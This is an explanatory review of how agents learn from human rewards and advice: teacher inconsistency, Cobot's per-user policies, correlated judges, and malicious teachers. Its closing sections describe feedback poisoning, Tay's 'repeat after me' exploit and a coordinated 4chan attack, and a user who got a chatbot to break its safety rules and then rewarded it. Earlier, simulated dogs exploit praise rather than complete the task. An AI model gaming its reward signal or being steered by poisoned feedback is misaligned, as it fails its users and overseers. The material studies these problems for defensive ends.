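The teachers fell into two large groups. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Most of these 16 knew the goal, since they had mentioned reaching the house when they described the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. But a learner that takes each reward to mean "correct move" will always conclude, wrongly, that the three backward steps on the path are correct.

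The researchers then had 180 people train dogs that really learned. Some dogs treated rewards as information about which action was correct, and others tried to maximise them. After ten game days, both kinds had learned to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably went into the house. The others walked up and down the path collecting praise. Their teachers saw this but did not cut the rewards. The dogs best able to plan ahead were also the best at exploiting praise, and they received slightly more of it.

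The task was teachable. A simulated teacher could train every kind of dog by giving a large reward only for reaching the house and punishing dogs for entering the garden or walking backwards. People didn't teach that way, and the result was much the same when another 180 people trained dogs that never made random moves.

A designer can deal with most of this by building an agent that treats rewards as messages, as TAMER does. This is probably easier than persuading every player to treat rewards as incentives. It doesn't help when teachers reward backward steps, because the message is wrong.

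### Reacting late, changing standards and getting tired

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much harm such a delay might do. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning and explained the best strategy for Mountain Car to them. Ten students then judged whether the car's last action was right, and the other ten suggested its next action. The students had about half a second to respond at each step.

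The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the judgements. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the judgements can't have been right much more than half the time, even though these students knew the solution. The researchers think late responses were the likely cause. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so "accelerate right" is still good advice half a second later, but a late "that was wrong" can be mistaken because the car may have done something different by then. The suggestions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, as one would expect if people were responding late.

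Lateness can combine badly with a preference for praise. In this study, 66% of the judgements were positive. Suppose that every judgement lands one step late, on an action that an untrained car picked at random from its three options, only one of which is right. Praise is then correct a third of the time and criticism two-thirds, so the teacher's consistency is

0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3 = 0.45

A person who knows exactly what the car should do would be teaching it slightly worse than a coin toss.

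Teachers also change their standards. In MacGlashan and colleagues' study, teachers praised or punished virtual dogs for the same step depending on how the dogs had behaved before, and *Pref-GUIDE* reports that people rated near-identical behaviour differently over a session. Ho and colleagues measured how quickly praise fades in one experiment where a dog improved for four days and then performed perfectly for a week. Rewards for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, on a scale from −1 to 1, but were still around 0.43 at the end of that week. While the dog's ability was changing, teachers' estimates of it had a correlation of 0.93 with its programmed ability, so their falling rewards probably reflected the dog's progress and not a loss of attention.

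There is less evidence about tiredness. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback as a session went on, which could mean that they were tired or that the agent no longer needed correcting. In Sophie's Kitchen, feedback rose, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to decline. People said they gave more once they realised their rewards were working. Being questioned may be more tiring than volunteering feedback. Bignold and colleagues cite research in which people who faced a stream of questions from a learner said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching.

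### How many signals does a poor teacher need?

If an agent gets several signals about the same action, it can go with the majority. With three signals it will misjudge the action if at least two are wrong. For a teacher with consistency C, the probability of this is

3C(1 − C)² + (1 − C)³

If C is 0.9, this comes to 0.027 + 0.001, or about 3%. If C is 0.6, it is 0.288 + 0.064, or about 35%. The second teacher was wrong 40% of the time to begin with, so two extra signals have barely helped. The last column of this table gives the smallest odd number of signals that brings the error below 5%:

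| Consistency | Error with one signal | Error with three signals | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 22% | 17 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 35% | 67 |

The number rises steeply because what counts is the distance from guessing. For teachers near 0.5, the number needed is roughly

2.7 × C(1 − C) / (C − 0.5)²

Halving the distance from 0.5 therefore means about four times as many signals. A teacher with a consistency of 0.55 needs about 270.

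The Deep TAMER trainers gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes. With that many, a teacher who needs three signals per action would settle more than 300 actions, but one who needs 67 would settle only about 15. Real agents do better because they generalise from one situation to similar ones. The ratio between the two teachers is more informative than these totals. The poorer one must give more than twenty times as many signals for the same result.

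The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random slips rather than misunderstandings. If a teacher with a consistency of 0.6 gets the same 40% of actions wrong every time, the agent will stay wrong about those actions however many signals it receives about them. The people who rewarded backward steps on the path were making this kind of mistake.

### When the agent acts on every piece of advice

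Some agents follow each suggestion immediately, including bad ones, instead of collecting votes and waiting for more evidence. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) studied one such agent in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*. It controlled a simulated robot that had to wipe a table, moving a cup out of the way as it went. The agent received 1 point for finishing and lost 0.01 for each intermediate step. A serious error, such as trying to wipe the spot where the cup stood, lost it 1 point and ended the attempt. The teachers were other programs that had already learned the task, and they suggested actions instead of giving rewards.

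With simulated teachers, the researchers could vary consistency separately from *frequency* (the probability that the teacher offers advice at a given step) and *obedience* (the probability that the learner follows it).

Consistency mattered much more than frequency. With perfect advice, learners did far better than without a teacher, even if they followed only a quarter of it. At a consistency of 0.75, they did no better than without a teacher, and more frequent advice made them slightly worse. At 0.8, their performance was still close to an untaught learner's, but at 0.95 they did almost as well as with a perfect teacher.

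It may seem odd that a teacher who is right three times out of four is no use. An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and following any bad suggestion ends the attempt. The learner's chances of getting through without following one are:

| Consistency | Steps with advice | Advice followed | Chance of avoiding bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | All | All | 0.3% |
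| 0.75 | A quarter | All | 28% |
| 0.75 | A quarter | A quarter | 73% |
| 0.95 | A quarter | All | 78% |

The third row shows why it can help to ignore a teacher. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments with inconsistent teachers, learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than learners that followed all of it, because they could often choose a better action themselves. The fully obedient learners did better when the teachers were consistent. Ignoring advice at random is a crude protection because it discards good advice at the same rate as bad.

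The researchers also compared a specialist teacher with an all-rounder. There are two ways to wipe the table, one shorter than the other. The specialist had nearly always taken the short route while learning, and had earned an average reward of 0.11 per attempt. The all-rounder had practised both routes about equally and averaged slightly below zero. The specialist's pupils learned only slightly faster than untaught learners and finished with similar results. The all-rounder's pupils learned faster and earned more, even though a developer choosing a teacher by its score would have picked the specialist.

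A beginner strays from the specialist's route into situations that the specialist had rarely or never seen, where the specialist's advice was little better than a guess. Ross and colleagues found the same weakness in clones of a flawless Mario player, but here it affects the teacher's advice as well as its demonstrations. A teacher's high score is weak evidence that it will be consistent in the situations where a beginner needs help.

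These results come from one small task with 53 states, where a bad suggestion was unusually harmful. In a game where a wrong move only wastes a second, a teacher with a consistency of 0.75 might be well worth having. In the experiments that varied consistency, each simulated teacher also made mistakes at a fixed rate regardless of the situation, which real people don't do.

### Fifty untrained teachers

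Most earlier studies of live teaching had fewer than ten teachers, often the algorithm's designers. Designers know how their algorithm uses feedback, so they may avoid giving late or contradictory feedback without noticing. A method that works for them may not work for other teachers.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing. Each person taught three of the games on the CREW platform: Bowling; the treasure hunt, in which the agent can see only part of the maze; and Hide-and-Seek, in which it chases a program-controlled opponent.

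Teachers moved the mouse up and down a scale while they watched, rather than pressing keys, so every decision the agent made received a rating. To allow for reaction time, the researchers matched each rating to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling and one second earlier in the other games. They chose these delays by testing themselves and used the same ones for every teacher.

The agent added the person's rating to the game's own reward and learned from the total. A second neural network learned to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped rating, and the second network supplied ratings for another ten. This network could save a teacher a lot of effort, but it would reproduce any mistakes the teacher made regularly.

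In the two maze games, the agents reached a success rate up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without a teacher, and matched its results in less than half the training time. They also clearly outperformed an updated version of Deep TAMER. After two minutes of feedback, they were exploring the maze faster than the untaught agents, although the untaught agents later caught up in exploration. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

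The agent added up human ratings like points, with a discount factor of 0.99. The same approach led Knox and Stone's agents to go in circles, and the scoring in the maze games may explain why it worked here. *Pref-GUIDE* gives the range of the ratings as −1 to 1, and the game deducted a point for every step. However generous the teacher, a step could never earn more than zero in total, so the agent gained nothing by going in circles, while reaching the target earned 10. Teachers who favour praise could therefore do much less harm here than in a task where they are the only source of reward.

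Before teaching, everyone took six short cognitive tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, reacted to a change of colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, recognised rotated shapes, found pieces that fitted together, and identified a maze from a video of someone moving through it. People who ranked higher on the tests tended to train better agents (p = 0.001), and the 15 with the highest scores got closer to the results of a reward function hand-designed by experts. The two tests with shapes were the best predictors overall. In Hide-and-Seek, people who reacted faster tended to train better agents, probably because their ratings were more likely to match the right action.

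It is less clear why recognising rotated shapes should make someone a better teacher. The skill might help a person follow what is happening in a maze, but people who concentrate hard on a test may also concentrate hard on teaching, and the study can't separate these explanations. Teachers in the study differed even though they all had the same instructions, interface and ten minutes, just as the best and worst TAMER trainers had differed. Zhang and colleagues did not try to correct for those differences.

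### Do non-experts teach well enough?

There is a good case that unskilled or inconsistent teachers can still train an agent. In Sophie's Kitchen, 17 of the 18 people taught the agent to bake the cake, despite their misplaced praise. The average teacher in GUIDE trained an agent that did better than one that learned alone. People in the dog experiments could tell how good their agent was, and they succeeded when it interpreted rewards as they intended.

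*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives similar support. Eight people rated clips of simulated robots, giving 100 ratings for each task they took on. Each person chose how many grades to use, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some used a grade only once, and people often gave different grades to clips with similar scores. Yet agents trained on their ratings did nearly as well as agents trained on error-free ratings that a program had derived from the score. The method tries to put clips in the same order as the person did and ignores how far apart the grades are, which probably helped it cope with eight different personal scales. The teachers also found the work easy, rating it 2.05 on a workload scale from 1 to 7.

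According to a review cited in the same paper, fewer than half of the preference-learning methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors. The optimistic results may therefore come from a favourable selection of methods and teachers.

A bigger problem is that "non-expert" in these studies usually means someone who hasn't studied machine learning, and even that was only partly true in Sophie's Kitchen, where players rated their experience at 3.7 out of 7 on average. They all presumably knew that eggs go in the bowl before the batter goes in the oven. The dog trainers could see the path and the house, and Bignold and colleagues explained the solution in advance. Such people are inexperienced teachers, but they can recognise good behaviour. None of these experiments tested teachers who couldn't, such as a chess beginner judging a quiet positional move.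 The closest is Cruz and colleagues' specialist, which was good at one half of a task and bad at the other, and it was hardly better than no teacher.

The reply therefore holds best when anyone can judge the game and the designer has allowed for how people naturally respond. If the designer hasn't done so, it can fail even in an easy game, as with the dogs that never went into the house.

Another option is to train the teachers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned a rule and then used it to compare 50 pairs of clips. One group learned to prefer the clip that collected more reward. The other learned to prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one in which the choices were closer to the best possible. Both groups' answers fitted their rule better than untrained people's did. The training helped agents that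 learned from the regret group's answers reach near-optimal behaviour more often, but agents that learned from the other group's answers did comparatively poorly. Teachers can therefore follow the designer's rule more consistently without producing better agents.

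## What happens when a few people do most of the teaching?

The people who taught Sophie, the virtual dogs and the GUIDE agents each had their own agent and a similar amount of time with it. When many people share one agent and can teach it as much as they like, a few of them may do most of the teaching. This happened with Cobot, an agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO.

### Nine things to say in a living room

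LambdaMOO, which opened in 1990, consists of rooms where users talk and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on one another. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users. It was popular before it could learn from rewards, because it could tell people whom they talked to most and who behaved like them. In May 2000 its designers also let it speak unprompted and learn from people's reactions. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes this experiment.

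Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- say nothing;
- start a topic, in one of four ways (announce that it wanted to discuss sports, announce that it wanted to discuss politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the Boston Globe);
- start a "roll call", in one of two ways;
- comment on the mood of the room, for example "It sure is quiet";
- introduce two people who hadn't yet interacted in front of it.

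A roll call was a local word game. Someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might announce "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would join in. Cobot made its own roll calls from a noun or verb phrase in the recent conversation.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted friendly verbs such as "hug" and unfriendly ones such as "spank" as weaker signals. It applied each signal to its latest unprompted action, which caused some errors because Cobot also answered questions. A user who hugged it for a good answer might unknowingly have rewarded an earlier unprompted remark about sports.

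Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. People responded to 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. The 254 people who responded at all were very unequal teachers:

| Actions the user responded to | Number of users |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 218 |
| 21 to 49 | 21 |
| 50 or more | 15 |

One person, User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the actions that got a response. User S, another of the most active teachers, responded to 69.

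### A separate policy for each user

The designers had expected a few people to do much of the training and didn't want them to control how Cobot treated everyone else. Cobot therefore learned a separate policy for each user from that person's feedback alone, and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies for the users in the room.

Two other reasons were that people in LambdaMOO had very different tastes, so who was present mattered more than almost anything else about a situation, and that Cobot had to learn quickly, before its teachers lost interest. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports under 700 feedback signals a month. A single policy would have needed far more to learn how the presence or absence of each of 250 people changed the best action.

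The method for mixing policies comes from *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* by Shelton, one of Cobot's designers. Shelton argues that rewards from different people aren't comparable, so someone who always gives +2 where a neighbour gives +1 shouldn't get twice as much control. The algorithm therefore gives everyone present the same total vote. It uses each person's rewards to estimate what they want, then puts most of their vote on the situations that matter most to them.

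In one of Shelton's examples, an agent moves around a track with two loops that meet in the middle. One user rewards it for going through a one-way door on the left, the other for going through one on the right, and after either door the agent has to come back round to the middle. An agent that adds the two users' rewards together does best by circling one loop forever, so one user gets everything and the other nothing. Averaging the two users' ideal policies is no better, because one policy goes left at almost every step and the other goes right, so the agent hovers near the middle. With Shelton's method, both users put most of their vote on the middle square, where the agent picks a direction at random and then goes quickly round that loop. If one user leaves, the agent switches to the other's preferred loop without new training.

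Researchers have since borrowed more from voting theory. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) adapts approval voting and the Borda count, in which voters rank the options, to choosing one policy for people who want different things.

A small group can still have advantages when every vote counts equally. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot's designers and "a few friendly users" tested it in a private room before it went public. Those sessions determined how often Cobot would speak unprompted, which affected everyone in the Living Room.

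### What Cobot learned

User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M gave the two types of roll call a combined probability of 0.99. The policy's entropy was 0.03, compared with 2.2 for a policy that chooses uniformly at random among all nine actions, so nearly all of that probability must have gone to one type. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for S gave these a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice.

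When M or S came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's tastes, and shifted back when they left. Isbell and colleagues ranked the nine actions by how much M had rewarded them and by how likely Cobot's policy for M was to choose them, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This is good evidence that Cobot learned what M rewarded, but it doesn't show whether the other people in the room enjoyed the result.

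A few other people's policies depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it there. P's preferences there apparently differed from P's preferences in the Living Room.

For the vast majority of users, Cobot learned a policy close to random choice. These users may not have had strong preferences, but most also gave too little feedback to reveal any. Twenty responses spread over nine actions is about two per action. If the feedback is a simple right-or-wrong signal, a teacher with a consistency of 0.8 needs to give seven signals per action, or 63 in all, to bring the error below 5%. At most 15 of the 254 users gave that many.

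A single pooled policy would therefore have been risky. Suppose everyone except M rewarded all nine actions about equally. The only pattern in the pooled feedback would then be M's preference for roll calls, and an agent that maximised pooled reward would start roll calls constantly, even when M was offline.

With separate policies, M has much less influence. Someone with no preferences gives the two roll calls a combined probability of 2/9, or 0.222. If M is in the room with four such people, and Cobot simply averages the five policies, the probability of a roll call is

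(0.99 + 4 × 0.222) / 5 = 0.376

That is still well above 0.222, because M is the only person in the room who has expressed a clear preference. The value falls back to 0.222 once M leaves.

### When satisfied teachers go quiet

In most reinforcement learning experiments, average reward rises as the agent improves, but Cobot's fell over the five months even as its policies for M and S came to match what those users had rewarded.

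Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that people's tastes changed, since LambdaMOO users valued novelty and something amusing in May could be irritating by July. The second is that people who were getting what they wanted stopped saying so. M and S both gave less feedback of either kind as the experiment went on. The researchers couldn't measure how much each factor contributed, and they couldn't repeat the experiment because no one could reassemble the same online community.

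Silence from teachers does little harm to a TAMER agent with one teacher, but it is dangerous for a shared agent that pools everyone's signals. Suppose ten people share an agent. Eight like what it does and have stopped responding, while two dislike it and punish it every day. All the recent feedback is negative, so the agent will abandon a popular behaviour, and the eight will have to start teaching again to get it back. Keeping a separate policy for each person prevents this, because two people's punishments can't alter what the agent has learned about the other eight.

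Who does most of the teaching also depends on who stays silent. At any moment, the people giving most of the feedback may be newcomers, people with unusual tastes or people who enjoy giving it. A developer who only counts feedback signals could easily mistake them for typical users.

### How many independent teachers is a group worth?

If a task has right answers, several teachers can outvote one another's mistakes. Suppose five people each judge a move correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

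10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So the group is right about 84% of the time, and a group of 25 such people is right 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument in 1785. When people are each right less than half the time, the majority does worse than its members. If five people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

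Real teachers often make the same mistakes, because they learned the game from the same videos or stood at the same bad viewing angle. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 if everyone always errs together. If each person's judgements have variance v, the average of n people's judgements has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

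The average of m independent people has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent teachers that the group is worth, its *effective number*:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 25 teachers with a correlation of 0.2, this is 25 / 5.8, or about 4.3. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which here is 5:

| Teachers | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | Effective number if ρ = 0.2 |
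|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

The effective number describes how steady the group's average is, which isn't quite the same as how often its majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximate conversion, which puts the 25 correlated teachers at about 82%, slightly below five independent ones. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the answer depends on how the errors come to be shared. Suppose that one time in five all 25 teachers simply repeat one person's judgement, and otherwise judge separately. The correlation is again 0.2, but the majority is right

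0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.983 = 0.926

of the time, or 93%. Copying one another now and then does limited damage.

The problem is worse if some situations mislead everybody. Suppose each teacher is right 80% of the time in four-fifths of situations but only 30% of the time in the rest, perhaps because a trap looks like a shortcut. Each teacher is still right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between teachers is 0.19. A majority of 25 is almost always right in the ordinary situations but right only 2% of the time about the trap, which makes it right 80% of the time overall. Adding more teachers cannot raise that figure. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the majority of a very large group is wrong exactly in those situations where the average member is more likely to be wrong than right.

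*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in a task where 100 people had judged each item, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human judgements were worth between four and six independent ones. This estimate is rough because Kohli drew the judgements from the pooled answers, which treats people as interchangeable. Nine AI models from seven companies were worth only a little over two independent judgements. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models and still got about two by the same measure, although other measures of the same panels ranged from 2.3 to 6.5. Game developers have begun to use AI models to score an agent's attempts, as in SIMA 2. Adding more models is evidently a poor way to correct errors they share.

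### Errors, tastes and gaps

Random error is the easiest problem for a small group of teachers to fix, because they can make up for their small number by patiently giving more signals.

More feedback from one person doesn't help when an agent treats that person's taste as everyone's. M wasn't wrong to like roll calls, but another 594 responses from M would only have strengthened the estimate, in an agent that pooled everyone's feedback, that LambdaMOO's users wanted them. The developer has to hear from other people or keep each person's preferences separate. Recording disagreement isn't enough if the learning method then discards it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined models that predict how people will rate a chatbot's answers. When annotators disagreed about which of two answers was better, the models' scores for the two answers were still about as far apart as when annotators agreed,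 even if the training data included every annotator's label.

An agent can also meet situations that nobody taught it about. If its only teacher always crosses the river by the bridge, the agent never sees how to use the boat, however carefully that person plays. Suppose each player has a one in ten chance of trying the boat. The probability that nobody tries it is 73% (0.9³) with three players and 4% with thirty. Thirty sessions by one player who always takes the bridge would still not teach the agent to use the boat. Training a separate policy for each player doesn't fill such gaps, and it leaves the agent with nothing to go on when it meets a new user. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites a study in which models that had learned individual annotators' habits were no better at predicting new annotators than models that used only the text.

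### Learning the teacher's quirks

Someone who supplies a large share of the training data can also leave habits in it that have nothing to do with the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such habits in three datasets that paid workers had written for training and testing language models. In one of them, OpenBookQA, one of the 84 workers wrote 24% of the 5,457 questions.

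The researchers first gave a language model each example along with its writer's identity. The model's accuracy rose in all three collections, from 52.2% to 56.4% in OpenBookQA, though one of the other increases could have been due to chance. They then trained the model to identify the writer from the text alone. It recognised OpenBookQA's most prolific writer well, scoring 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications.

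Finally, they tested the model on examples by people whose work wasn't in its training data. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions from five held-out groups of less active writers than on a random selection of questions. In the other two collections, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

To check whether those writers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of the work of each collection's most prolific writers into the training data, one writer at a time. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been doing worse because it hadn't learned the writer's habits, not because the questions were harder. Accuracy hardly changed in the third collection, MNLI, which had over 400,000 examples and whose most active writers had contributed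 smaller shares. Geva and colleagues didn't run this check on the groups of less active writers, where accuracy had dropped most.

A game agent could pick up habits in the same way. If the main demonstrator jumps before opening every door, a clone will jump too, and a test on more of that person's play will count the jump as correct. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on data from people who contributed nothing to the training data, which would expose the habit.

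Imitation can exaggerate a teacher's habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to explain their answers in the style of particular annotators. It warns that an imitation that scores higher than the human reference has become more recognisable, like a caricature, but not more authentic.

A newer and much broader test complicates the idea that agents learn most from whoever teaches most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) used 15 algorithms to predict how individual people would rate text in 46 datasets. Predictions weren't significantly better for people who had rated more of the texts, and they were worse for people who often disagreed with others. The algorithms use other people's ratings to help predict each person's, which works well for conventional raters but badly for eccentric ones. Cobot learned about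 M only from M's feedback, so an unusual taste was no obstacle, but M had to give a lot of feedback.

### The case for a few teachers

Developers often use small groups on purpose. Geva and colleagues describe the usual practice as recruiting workers, screening them and having the best ones produce most of the data.

One advantage of having few teachers is that the agent behaves more coherently, because it has fewer conflicting habits to reconcile. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that their results favour working on guidelines that help annotators agree over collecting more data. That follows if the aim is to predict the annotators, but guidelines can also make people agree on the wrong thing, so that their errors become more correlated.

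A developer can also train a few people properly. By the calculation above, raising one teacher's accuracy from 70% to 84% helps as much as adding four independent teachers at 70%, and it takes less of people's time once the training is over. If the extra teachers share the first one's errors, training has an even larger advantage. Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, while its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

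Small groups are also easier to hold to account. A developer can ask one of five known teachers why they punished a move, but would struggle to question 218 people who each gave twenty signals or fewer. In LambdaMOO, a small trusted group dealt with a different problem, users who made Cobot flood the room with text. Cobot's owners and a set of named regulars could order it to ignore those users.

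All this depends on choosing the right people, which is difficult without a way to estimate each teacher's reliability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' demographics and their psychological and behavioural traits did not predict how inconsistent they would be in two datasets. Inconsistency depended on the combination of person and subject, and wasn't confined to a few careless people. Someone who judges driving reliably may be erratic about combat, so a developer would have to test candidates on each part of the game.

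The most skilled candidates may not make the best group either. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate AI judges. In each panel, they replaced up to two members, ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, with judges ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. The panels became more varied, and their majority verdicts were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the strong judges had been making the same mistakes. Finding those replacements required an answer key, which a developer who relies on human teachers may not have.

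## What can malicious teachers do?

Teachers who are accurate and varied must also want the agent to do well. In a public game, anyone who can reward or punish a shared agent can do so dishonestly, and the agent receives the same kind of number whether the feedback is honest or not.

### Four motives behind one signal

Teachers with different motives can give an agent identical punishments. Suppose the players of an online game share a guard at a village gate, and one player punishes the guard whenever it closes the gate at night. The player may belong to a rival village and want raiders to get in (sabotage). They may enjoy watching wolves wander through the market (mischief). They may own a shop outside the walls and want customers to reach it (self-interest). Or they may believe that a village should take in travellers who arrive late (honest disagreement).

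The developer needs to tell these players apart because they call for different responses. A prankster will probably leave if nothing visible happens, while a saboteur with something to gain may be more patient. A player who honestly disagrees may have a point, and can explain it if the developer asks.

The shopkeeper may want the guard to be good at everything else, so most of their feedback could be useful, but they have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods for learning from people with different preferences and proves that people can gain by misreporting theirs under both. With one method, a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, make the shared policy almost arbitrarily bad. The other is designed to help whoever is worst off, which gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are.

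People can also teach bad behaviour without meaning to teach anything. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got a chatbot to break its safety rules and then responded positively. The user may just have been pleased, but a system that learns from approval would treat the harmful answer as a good one.

### Why deliberate errors do more damage

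A saboteur's signals all push the agent the same way, so they don't cancel out as a careless teacher's random errors tend to. A saboteur can also choose where to use them, and they work best in situations that few other people teach.

Suppose an agent goes with the majority of the signals it has received about an action. If honest teachers have given *n* signals with consistency C, the correct signals outnumber the wrong ones on average by

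n × (2C − 1)

Saboteurs win the vote if they give more false signals than that:

| Honest signals about the action | False signals needed if C = 0.8 | False signals needed if C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 13 | 5 |
| 100 | 61 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 601 | 201 |

In the top row, four of the five honest signals are right when C is 0.8, and four false signals turn that 4–1 majority into a 4–5 minority. Four people who guessed would reverse the result only if they all guessed wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 16. If the agent receives 100,000 signals, the four false ones are 0.004% of the total. Honest lessons about similar situations would offer some protection, but the agent can also apply a false lesson to those situations.

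*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared teachers who mislabel deliberately with careless ones. The researchers trained a small language model to recognise offensive messages from 200 examples, split among simulated users with about ten each. When every user labelled honestly, the model's error rate was 4%. It rose to 31% when half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, and to 16% when half were lazy trolls who labelled 80% of their messages at random.

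The lazy trolls labeled at random, so they were right half the time and gave half as many wrong labels as the deliberate trolls. They also did slightly less than half the damage. In this test, the deliberate trolls did more harm mainly because more of their labels were wrong. Neither group was trying to teach the agent a particular behavior.

### What did Tay learn?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within about 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or favourable to Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. It is unclear how much of this behaviour Tay learned from users, though people often cite it as the standard example of users teaching an AI system to behave badly.

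People certainly organised an attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. IEEE Spectrum's report in the AI Incident Database describes a post on the message board 4chan that linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning. Users could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever they wrote, according to a Verge report that is also in the AI Incident Database. IEEE Spectrum calls this a built-in function, although Microsoft doesn't seem to have confirmed that publicly.

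Other evidence suggests that Tay did learn. Microsoft's launch material said "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and the company's first response to the scandal said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016). The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of machine-learning attacks compiled by Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, says that Tay used its conversations as training data. It classifies the incident as poisoning, which means corrupting a system through what it learns from. Tay also made offensive remarks that users had not asked for. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler.

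But an unprompted remark didn't necessarily come from the trolls. Microsoft had built Tay from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, and either could have been the source. It's also unclear whether what Tay learned from one user affected its replies to others. Snopes (2016) quotes the official website as saying that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", which could mean that Tay learned separately from each user.

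Tay is therefore strong evidence that hostile users can find a public agent and organise against it within hours, but it gives little evidence about how quickly their feedback can change the agent. This distinction matters because filtering the training data wouldn't have stopped Tay from repeating insults on request.

### BlenderBot 3 and its public

Meta published much more about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down and choose a reason for a thumbs down. Meta knew about Tay and expected some users to misbehave.

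*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early sample in which paid workers judged 31% of users' messages to be bad, and 42% of those bad messages to be rude or inappropriate. That is about 13% of everything users wrote. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later analysed a much larger collection, with over 155,000 pieces of feedback. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, but this figure depends on a threshold they call relatively arbitrary. They counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so two flags in a 25-message conversation were enough.

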